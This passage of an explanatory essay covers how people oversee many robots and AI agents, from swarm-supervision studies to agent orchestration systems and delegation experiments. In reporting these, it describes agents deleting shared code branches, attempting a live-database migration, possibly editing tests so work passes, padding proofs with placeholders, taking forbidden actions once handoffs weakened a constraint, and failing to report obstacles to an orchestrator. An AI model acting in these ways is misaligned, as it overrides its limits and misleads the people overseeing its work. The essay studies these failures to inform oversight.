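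Anthropic's staff have moved further away from reading each step. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring pipelines of agents and building tools to make the agents' work visible.

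Summaries of the report differ on how much meta-work there is. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, says it rose from 10 to 22 percent of agent sessions in six months, counting managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian, describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, more than double the share a year earlier. The share at least doubles in both accounts, but 22 percent of sessions is not necessarily 22 percent of employees' time.

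Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waits for human input cause 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions. Neely points out, however, that waiting measured by the clock includes time when an agent is idle because somebody has gone home for the night. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it does not, idle agents are a poor reason to hurry the people who check them.

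### Where step-by-step review still helps

Neely criticizes routine approvals but argues that people learn what a system actually does by reading every output early in a deployment. The engineer could read all 100 commands from the first migration agent and discover that it deletes the old copy of the data before running the tests. Adding one line to the instructions would then protect the other 199 services. Because this review is short, the engineer is less likely to tire than during a weekend of answering prompts, and what they learn stays useful.

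Step-by-step review can also stop an irreversible action before it happens. If an agent deletes the only copy of the customer records on Saturday, a check on Monday can detect the loss but cannot repair it. Anthropic's internal incident log describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another that attempted a migration on a live database. In the announcement that made automated checks the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

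Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one properly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agent actions on its public API, which other companies use to access its models, appeared irreversible. At that rate, 160 of the migration's 20,000 actions would need careful review, and the engineer could spend a minute on each in under three hours. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of individual actions, and a job that involves deleting old data may well have more irreversible ones. The engineer would also need to identify these actions before they run, using either automated checks or rules written after reading the first agents' work.

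## What happened when operators commanded goals or groups instead of single robots?

A person who has to deal with every agent individually runs short of time and careful attention. Robotics researchers tried to get around this by letting the operator give one order to a whole group, or name a task and let software choose the robots. Few of these experiments had the operator specify a full desired state. In most, the operator named a task or an area to search, and the robots planned the steps.

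### How effort grows with the size of the team

Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues classify robot teams by how fast the operator's effort grows as robots are added. In the simplest class, it does not grow. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* gives the example of a fixed formation, in which a person drives one robot and the others keep their places around it. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) assigns a human role to each class. A commander gives single commands to the entire team, an operator commands robots individually, and a coordinator controls robots whose work depends on one another.

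If $n$ is the number of robots and $c$ the effort of one command or one adjustment, the three roles cost roughly

$$E_{\text{commander}} = c, \qquad E_{\text{operator}} = cn, \qquad E_{\text{coordinator}} = c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The last expression is only one example of growth faster than $n$. It assumes the person has to sort something out between every pair of robots, which makes 6 pairs for four robots, 28 for eight and 66 for twelve. Most real tasks have fewer dependencies, but even two robots can take all of a person's time. If they are pushing a box together and the person steers them by hand, one at a time, the box stops whenever the person neglects both, so the person must always be steering one or the other. The basic fan-out formula covers only the operator's case.

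The engineer in the Monday migration can write one instruction for 200 agents as quickly as for 2. Visiting all 200 for 4 minutes each would take more than 13 hours. The 200 agents also form 19,900 pairs, and spending ten seconds on each pair would take 55 hours.

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) gave operators 4, 8 or 12 robots in search-and-rescue experiments. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 and got worse from 8 to 12, while workload rose throughout. Lee and colleagues put the limit for direct control at somewhere between 8 and 12 robots, though performance per robot was already falling before that.

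Adding a second operator did not change much. Lee, Chien and colleagues had two operators supervise 24 robots, either with 12 each or as a "call center" in which both helped whichever robots needed it. Operators with their own robots searched slightly more ground but found no more victims. Having software decide which robot the operator should attend to next was also disappointing. Lewis compared queues that dictated the order with alarms that let the operator choose, and in two experiments people did worse with the queues than the researchers had predicted.

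Automating part of the operator's job offered greater gains. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found that navigation limited the number of robots one person could control, and recommended automating it while leaving target recognition to people. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, reports another search-and-rescue study whose results strongly favoured coordinated over manual control.

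### Calling plays

A quarterback calls a practised play by name instead of telling each of ten teammates where to move. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and others developed Playbook, an interface that applies this idea to robots. The operator can call a play for one robot or several, or take over and set waypoints (points on a map that a robot drives to in turn).

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. In the first of three experiments, the interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did better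 when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results than the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

The benefit of flexible delegation vanished as the team grew, which weakens the case for using it with large fleets. One possible explanation is that the operator has to choose how to command each robot as well as what to command, and a busy operator does not have time for the extra decision. The experiment does not settle whether this was the cause. It also stopped at eight robots, the team size at which performance peaked in the rescue experiments.

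### Letting a planner assign the vehicles

With Playbook, the operator still decides which robots carry out each play. At MIT, Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and others studied systems in which software makes that decision too. The operator supervises a simulated network of different types of uncrewed vehicles, while algorithms running across the network assign tasks and plan routes. Occasionally, the software prompts the operator to consider a new plan.

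In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted operators to replan at three different rates. Frequent replanning could cause high workload and eventually worsen the whole system's performance. Some operators ignored the prompts and imposed quick new plans of their own, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from operating at full capacity.

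People with video game experience tended to go along with the software more, and did better. People with negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft did worse. These are correlations, so distrust may not have caused the poor scores. Accepting the software's plans also helps only when the plans are good, and would do damage if the software had failed to account for something.

If too many prompts are harmful, designers could let operators choose their own rate. In a follow-up study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found that most operators changed the rate, and that they managed their workload by regulating how often they switched tasks. But the rate they started with influenced the rates they chose, and those who started with frequent prompts had significantly lower performance. *Assessing Operator Strategies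 for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that operators favoured particular intervals wherever they had started. Both findings can be true if operators move gradually towards a rate they like. Either way, the designer's default partly determines the rate an operator uses.

The RoboFlag results seem to support intervention, while the MIT results seem to count against it. The difference probably lies in what the person knew. Manual control in RoboFlag let people handle situations that no play covered, whereas the MIT operators who forced new plans were overriding software that was already doing the task well.

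### One commander and more than 100 robots

The largest trials took place outdoors, in the OFFSET program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The program started in 2017 and held six field exercises. It aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). At the last exercise, held in an army training town in Tennessee in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

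The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a model of the town from above. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in phases, sending out many vehicles each time. The commander could also order single tactics, such as surveying a building. The commander either picked the vehicles for each tactic or left the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which looked for nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The vehicles planned their own routes.

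To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and background noise with a meter. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and hearing load. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so they estimated visual load with a model. The combined estimate ranged from 0 to 100 and updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or above counted as overload.

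Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in overload, equivalent to about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. In a summary from Oregon State University (2024), Adams says that the estimates crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their missions. Overload was unevenly spread and did not correspond to swarm size.

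| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9 percent |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5 percent |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7 percent |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated | 6.1 percent |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | None |

The same person commanded both shifts on 11 November, indoors because of rain, and was in overload about ten times as often with 26 vehicles as with 80. Weather, missions and equipment failures varied too much to isolate the effect of swarm size from the table. Still, if effort had grown in proportion to the number of robots, overload should have been more frequent with 80 vehicles.

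The commanders' activities better explain their workload. Both said that picking vehicles by hand raised it. One described being "stuck in the mud" whenever automatic allocation was unreliable, with no attention left for higher-level work. Equipment trouble also raised workload. The longest spell of overload came on 17 November, while the mobile network kept failing. The team had just restarted with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to give them orders that would not go through.

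Spectators also contributed to overload. On 16 November the team wanted to show distinguished visitors as many moving vehicles as possible. During the 35-minute visit, 16.2 percent of estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7 percent for the rest of the shift. When many vehicles launch together they block one another, and a commander would normally wait for them to clear the blockages themselves. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in early and issued extra orders.

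Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and the trials show that a single human can command a swarm. But both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years. Although only one person commanded the swarm, others monitored safety in the field, changed batteries and revived vehicles that the exercise had put out of action, and a team member often told the commander which tactics to issue.

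The workload figures are also rough, because they came from neural networks trained on people supervising one simulated aircraft. The noise meter broke down in every shift, and random values based on its good readings filled the gaps. Stress seems to have pushed the estimates of physical load too high. Visual load was probably one of the heaviest parts of the job, but using an average value for it would hide any peaks and make the estimates too low at those moments. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the estimates averaged about 47. Nobody commanded the same swarm robot by robot for comparison, so the trials don't measure how much effort the group commands saved.

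### When a swarm does better if left alone

The commander who cleared blockages for the visitors may have interrupted vehicles that needed only a little more time. Researchers at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon have studied a related effect called neglect benevolence. They work with swarms in the strict sense, in which no central program assigns the robots and each one follows simple rules about its neighbours. Such a swarm needs time to settle after a command. If an operator tells scattered robots to gather and then sends them north too soon, the stragglers may lose touch with the group and stay behind.

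*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* defines the idea formally. Put simply, if $P(d)$ is how well the swarm performs when the operator waits $d$ seconds before the next command, neglect benevolence means that

$$P(d) > P(0) \quad \text{for some } d > 0.$$

A swarm's performance can first improve with neglect, so the operator has to find the right moment to return rather than return as quickly as possible. Neglect time describes the opposite case, in which an agent's performance gets worse while the operator is away.

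That moment is harder to find when information arrives late. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues point out in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* that operators are often far from the swarm and have poor communications. In a related experiment, reported in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), they had people guide a swarm to find targets. Delays made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted its current state helped remove the problem. The experiment also produced evidence of neglect benevolence, and operators settled on two different, equally successful strategies for using it.

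Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, asked participants to change a swarm's shape and found that they learned to time their commands close to the calculated optimum. Displays that showed how close the robots were to agreement could improve their performance. The skill therefore seems to depend on seeing whether the swarm is still settling, which a person cannot judge from the position of any single robot.

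### What the commanders lost

Group commands freed the OFFSET commanders from steering individual vehicles, but made it harder to know what had happened to each one. The display coloured vehicles by the tactic they shared, and showed a vehicle's battery, equipment and connection only when the commander pointed at it. This worked well until the commander needed to know about individual vehicles. The highest workload estimate of the whole exercise came on the visitors' day, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished or had been put out of action. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came during another attempt to count the working vehicles.

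Failures were hard to follow for a similar reason, since a vehicle with an order was not necessarily carrying it out. In the last shift, a commander sent five drones to a target that required several at once, and only one took off. On 17 November, in strong wind, drones of one model started falling out of the sky almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving their positions, and several minutes passed before the commander could start calling them back, while teammates pressed for the order. At another point, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and the commander who sent out vehicles anyway called it "flying blind". Adams and colleagues did not measure how many failures the commanders missed or how late they noticed them, so low workload in these trials is not evidence of good awareness.

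Trust was the most fragile part of commanding groups. In some early shifts with both real and simulated vehicles, a commander was told to launch only simulated ones, because real drones could have endangered the safety crew. The dispatcher would assign either kind, so the commander could not use it and went through the staging area choosing vehicles one by one. The distrust was justified, but one missing constraint had forced the commander to go back from commanding a group to commanding individual robots, with the workload that brings.

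### What carries over to software agents

The engineer in the migration can face almost the same problem as the dispatcher. If the engineer cannot tell the agents to leave the payroll service alone until the accountants have finished, he or she has to approve each agent's start by hand, even though 199 of the 200 have nothing to do with payroll. Working around that one missing constraint can take more attention than the rest of the goal saves.

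The case for waiting applies only partly to AI agents. If an agent moves a service, sees a test fail and goes back to fix it, an engineer who steps in as soon as a row turns red may disrupt a repair that was about to succeed. An agent that has misunderstood its task does not correct itself in this way. Waiting makes sense where the agents' own checks can detect the error, so the engineer has to know which errors those checks can detect.

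Robots are a poor comparison for the reading that a supervisor of AI agents has to do. The OFFSET vehicles searched for printed tags, a little like the square codes on parcels. On-board software identified each tag and showed the commander an icon for a hostile fighter or a bomb, so the commander never had to judge a picture. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connections were unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload.

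Software agents produce text and code, and somebody who wants to know whether the work is good has to read it, or trust a check that stands in for reading. If $r$ is the time it takes to review one agent's result, the person's effort is closer to

$$E(n) = c + rn$$

than to $c$. With half an hour to write the goal and 4 minutes for each result, the migration takes the engineer almost 14 hours, of which the command accounts for 30 minutes. Wang, Hsu and colleagues proposed the same division of labour for robots, with movement automated and recognition left to people, and in software the part left to people can be most of the job. A list of green services removes the term $rn$ only as far as the tests behind it are sound. A drone could not repaint the tag it was looking for, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the test that turns its row green.

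The OFFSET commanders also chose from a fixed library of tactics whose behaviour they knew well because they had helped build the system. An agent with a language model may carry out the same instruction using a method the engineer has never seen, so an engineer who has supervised work on 50 services is less able to predict how the agent will handle the 51st than a commander who has supervised 50 building surveys is to predict the next survey.

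Conflicts can be harder to spot and prevent among agents that share a system than among robots. When one robot gets in another's way, the blocked vehicle stops and appears on the display as blocked. When two teams' swarms worked in the training town together, the organisers divided it down the middle. The 200 migration agents share the old database, which can't be divided by location. A lead agent that hands out work to helper agents could take over some of the dispatcher's job of keeping them apart, but it would first have to detect the conflict. If one agent locks a table of customer records that every service uses, the other 199 sessions may show only a slow query.

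## How do agent systems turn one goal into work for many agents?

An orchestrator is a program or lead agent that splits a goal into tasks and hands them to other agents. The dispatcher in the OFFSET trials did a small part of this, choosing vehicles for tactics that the commander had already picked. Three software projects from 2026 delegated much more of the work. OpenAI's orchestrator is a fairly simple program that reads a list of tickets. At Anthropic, one AI agent led 999 others through a mathematical proof, and in a separate project 16 agents wrote a compiler without an orchestrator.

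### A ticket list as the desired state

Kotliarskyi and colleagues built Symphony to get past the limit of three to five coding sessions per engineer. It works from Linear, a task tracker in which each ticket has a status, such as Todo, In Progress or Done, and can name other tickets that have to come first. Every 30 seconds, unless the user changes the interval, Symphony goes through the same steps:

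1. It checks the agents already at work. If one has shown no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and schedules another attempt. If somebody has closed or cancelled the ticket, Symphony stops the agent and deletes its working folder.
2. It fetches the open tickets and sorts them by priority and then by age.
3. It starts an agent, in a folder of its own, for each ticket that is not waiting for another one, up to a default limit of ten agents at once.

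After a failed attempt, Symphony waits 10 seconds before trying again, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. When an agent stops normally, Symphony rechecks the ticket a second later and starts a new session if the ticket is still open.

This is a reconciliation loop, and it recovers from crashes much as Kubernetes does. After a restart, Symphony reads the ticket list and the folders and carries on, so it needs no database of its own. But while a Kubernetes controller counts the copies that are running, Symphony reads a ticket's status, which the agent working on the ticket usually sets. The loop will replace an agent that has died, but it won't detect poor work if the agent has moved its ticket forward.

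A person has to compare the result with the original goal. A run can end with the ticket in a status such as "Human Review". A designer who asked for a new feature gets a review packet that includes a video of the feature working.

For the Monday migration, the engineer could file 200 tickets and mark the payroll ticket as blocked by a ticket assigned to the accountants. Agents could then start the other 199 without anyone approving each one. But Symphony treats a cancelled ticket as finished by default, so if an accountant cancels the blocking ticket to file a better one, an agent may start moving payroll within half a minute.

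Symphony can also help split a goal into tickets. An engineer files a ticket asking for a plan, and an agent writes one after reading the code and the team's documents. Once the engineer approves the plan, the agent turns it into a tree of tickets with dependencies. In one such tree, agents upgraded a software library only after other agents had moved the project to a new build tool. Agents also file tickets for improvements they notice while working. People evaluate these tickets, and agents later work on many of them, so some of the desired state comes from the agents.

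On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged code changes rose by 500 percent in the first three weeks, to six times what it had been. This does not show that the teams produced six times as much useful software. The figure covers only some teams over those three weeks, with no comparison group. One ticket can produce several merged changes, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that people now try ideas they would not have bothered with before. They give no figures for defects or for changes that somebody later had to undo. Six times as many changes also need six times as much review, unless people review each one less carefully, and the 500 percent figure does not show whether they did.

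Since the engineers could no longer correct an agent midway, they responded to poor results by improving the conditions for the next agent. They added tests of the whole product, gave agents control of a browser and documented more clearly what good work looks like. They also started giving agents objectives instead of treating them as fixed steps in a process. At first they had asked agents only to write the code, but the agents could also read reviewers' comments and respond to them.

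### One lead and 999 helpers

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a human author would skip as obvious.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating well. The effort succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Any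 agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents did not have to edit the same ones.

Peng directed the September run lightly, occasionally saying what to prove next ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority") but not how to prove it.

For the November run, Zhang and colleagues removed Prove2Me and the researcher's direction. They gave 1,000 agents the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, each with a one-line description. They also supplied the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) from the September proof. They told one agent, the lead, to split the problem and assign the parts. They told the other 999, the helpers, to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. During the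 run, the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so the lead didn't have to deal with them one by one. If it had, it would have had 103 seconds for each agent over the entire run. The database could handle 1,000 agents writing at the same time. Each agent had its own isolated machine, because earlier runs had overloaded a single shared one at about 100 agents. An agent wrote its proof on a separate copy of the code, checked it with Lean and submitted it to the shared version, where a grader checked it again.

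| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | A lead agent and 19 automatic reminders |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A general-purpose database and Git |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the models | About 6 billion tokens (pieces of words) | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

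Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the public model. At that price, the November output would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

The table does not isolate the effect of removing the researcher, because the November agents also ran on a newer model, started with lemmas that the September agents had already proved, and had 59 milestones. Choosing good milestones is a large part of splitting up a problem. Zhang and colleagues call the run a toy experiment, but it shows that once the target statements and the check exist, a fleet can do the remaining splitting, assigning and proving without anyone steering it.

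Lean also makes delegation unusually safe, because a mistake in assigning work cannot make a false theorem pass. If the lead garbles a lemma when assigning it, the helper may fail to prove it or prove something nobody can use, but this only wastes time and tokens. Even failed attempts can leave something useful, since a lemma with a valid proof stays valid. About 7 percent of the September proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

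Agents could still get past a check like this by filling a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder, "sorry", or by proving a theorem that only resembles the intended one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the September proof has no such placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and the two matched.

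### Sixteen agents and a set of tests

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a setup with no lead agent and almost no communication between agents. Each agent ran in an endless loop, with instructions to break the problem into pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the compiler was perfect. To claim a piece of work, an agent put a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same piece, Git, the software that combined their changes, rejected the second claim, and that agent had to find something else.

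The tests served as the goal. As long as hundreds of them failed for different reasons, each agent could pick one to work on. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and warns that the tests have to be "nearly perfect" or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic testing of new changes and enforced it more strictly.

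The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system. This was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by improving the test, without adding a leader. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the Linux files, and the new compiler handled a random selection of the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down further. This let the agents work on different bugs again. They needed another technique to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

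The project took two weeks and just under 20,000 dollars. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler passes 99 percent of most test suites. It can build a working Linux for three families of processors, as well as several large programs and the game *Doom*. It also has clear shortfalls:

- For one early stage of starting up an ordinary PC, it falls back on GCC, because its own output is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.
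- Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- Its own code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

The last two shortfalls may be partly due to the check, since compiler tests mostly measure whether a program behaves correctly, not whether it is fast or has readable source code. But Carlini assigned agents to both problems, tried hard to fix several of the shortfalls, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models might do better with the same tests.

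Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had less success with unstructured teams. Its agents avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the big tasks. Cursor then divided the work among a planner, an executor that acted as the only lead, workers and a judge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they are peers with no clear hierarchy.

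Carlini's agents were also peers, and they managed as long as the tests divided the work for them. A detailed enough check can apparently do part of an orchestrator's job, because it gives each agent a separate task and shows when that task is finished.

### When does a hierarchy beat a single agent?

These projects don't show what one agent, or a differently organised team, would have achieved with the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets for teams and single agents. In the table, "independent" agents work on the task separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

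| Type of task | Single agent succeeds | Change with a lead and helpers | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 percent | +80.8 percent | +57 percent |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 percent | +0.2 percent | −35 percent |
| Office tasks | 62.9 percent | −1.2 percent | −11 percent |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2 percent | −3.1 percent | −14.9 percent |
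| Command-line tasks | 34.4 percent | −19.2 percent | +1.7 percent |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8 percent | −50.3 percent | −70.0 percent |

The lead and helpers did better than independent agents on five of the six task types but clearly beat a single agent on only one. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can examine a company's filings, news and operations separately before the lead agent combines their findings. Crafting in *Minecraft*, by contrast, goes step by step. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting agent had anything useful to do.

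Kim and colleagues conclude from their data that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. The rule works fairly well above that threshold, where a lead agent with helpers did worse than a single agent on all three types of task. Below the threshold, it is a poor guide. Single agents did almost equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet using a lead with helpers raised success by four-fifths on the first and cut it by a fifth on the second. Whether a task divides naturally seems to matter more than how hard it is.

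From the text of the agents' traces, Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead only 4.4 times. These figures need to be read with some care. Teams failed the task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the trace-based estimates did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

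The experiment also used models from 2025 in teams of no more than four, so it provides little evidence about 1,000 agents on a current model. Because the budgets were equal, it didn't test a common reason for using a fleet, which is to spend more to finish sooner.

A newer paper, *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result for simple research. It tested four models on requests for lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either one agent searched the web for all the facts, or an orchestrator passed the questions to helpers that used the same model and could search. In 32 comparisons, the team did worse than the single agent 21 times when the orchestrator had to delegate and 22 times when it could choose whether to.

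The gap between the single agent and the team was small for facts the models could have learned in training. For more recent facts, the single agent averaged 75 percent correct, while the team averaged 66 percent with compulsory delegation and 64 percent with optional delegation. With GPT-5, accuracy on recent economic growth rates fell from 89 percent to 35 percent under compulsory delegation. These models are more than a year old. But the questions were independent of one another, which should have favoured a team, so the problem must have been in the delegation itself.

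### How a goal changes on the way down

An orchestrator has to restate the goal for each helper, and it can add false information when it does. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, one orchestrator had to find the publication year of a book called *The Calamity Club*. It mistook the book for a film and told its helper to find the release year of the most notable film with that title. The helper had no information showing that the original request was about a book.

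Restating a task can also lose requirements. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, includes a setup where an orchestrator describes the work to a coding agent in its own words. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on. These omissions accounted for just over half of the 54 builds that failed to meet their required format. An agent that reads the requirements and writes the code itself avoids this risk.

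A third kind of distortion is harder to spot because no information is lost. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to send a summary to a supplier. A reviewing agent notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

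Sun and colleagues tested this in 1,296 simulated office tasks. The reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every task, and only the handoff varied. When the handoff copied the obstacle in full, the next agent never took a forbidden action. When the information was compressed several times, 97.2 percent of handoffs no longer treated the obstacle as binding, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 31.9 percent of cases. When the handoff left someone else to take responsibility for the problem, 76.7 percent no longer treated the obstacle as binding, but the next agent took a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases. These results show how a constraint can lose its force, but the researchers deliberately produced each kind of handoff, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

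In one set of tests, an explicit label telling the agent to stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4 percent. In the migration, an agent told "do not start payroll until the accountants have finished" should therefore be less likely to start too soon than one told "the accountants are still working on payroll".

Small losses add up over several layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this in a simple way. If each handoff loses a share $\varepsilon$ of what the person intended, the share lost after $k$ handoffs is

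$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handoff loses 3 percent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten loses about 26 percent.

Most fleets are wide rather than deep, which changes the risk. If the engineer instructs a lead and the lead instructs 200 helpers, each instruction passes through two handoffs. If the 3 percent is the chance that a handoff goes wrong, about 12 of the 200 services would get a wrong instruction on average. That average combines two very different cases. There is a 3 percent chance that the lead misunderstands the engineer and misdirects all 200 helpers. Otherwise, only about six services get a wrong instruction. The engineer should therefore spend more time checking the lead's understanding of the goal than checking any single instruction to a helper.

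The formula assumes that every handoff loses something and that nothing gets repaired. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) challenges the first assumption. Strong models told to pass a message on faithfully did not degrade it along the chain, while weak models did. The second assumption held up better. Errors inserted into chains of weak models survived to the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases.

An orchestrator can't just pass a message on, because it has to turn one goal into many different tasks. But it can write each task in its own words and attach the person's constraints unchanged, which is close to the full copies that Sun and colleagues tested. Symphony avoids much of the problem by inserting a ticket's text into the agent's prompt without having another model rewrite it, but the risk returns when an agent writes the ticket.

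### What gets lost on the way up

Helpers also have to send information about their work back to the orchestrator. In the research experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator received only each helper's final answer. One orchestrator told its helper to get growth rates from the World Bank's website, but the site blocked the helper's program. The helper didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling helpers to report such failures brought only limited gains.

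Orchestrators also rejected correct reports. When a helper gave a book's publication year as 2016, the orchestrator recalled 2022 and decided the helper was wrong, even though the orchestrator's instructions described the helper as a specialist in factual questions.

Tomašev and colleagues consider longer chains, in which agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C. A may be unable to monitor C directly. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary, such as a quality score and the resources C used, so that A has to judge only how well B monitors. A signature proves who wrote the summary and that nobody has altered it since, but not that B checked the right things.

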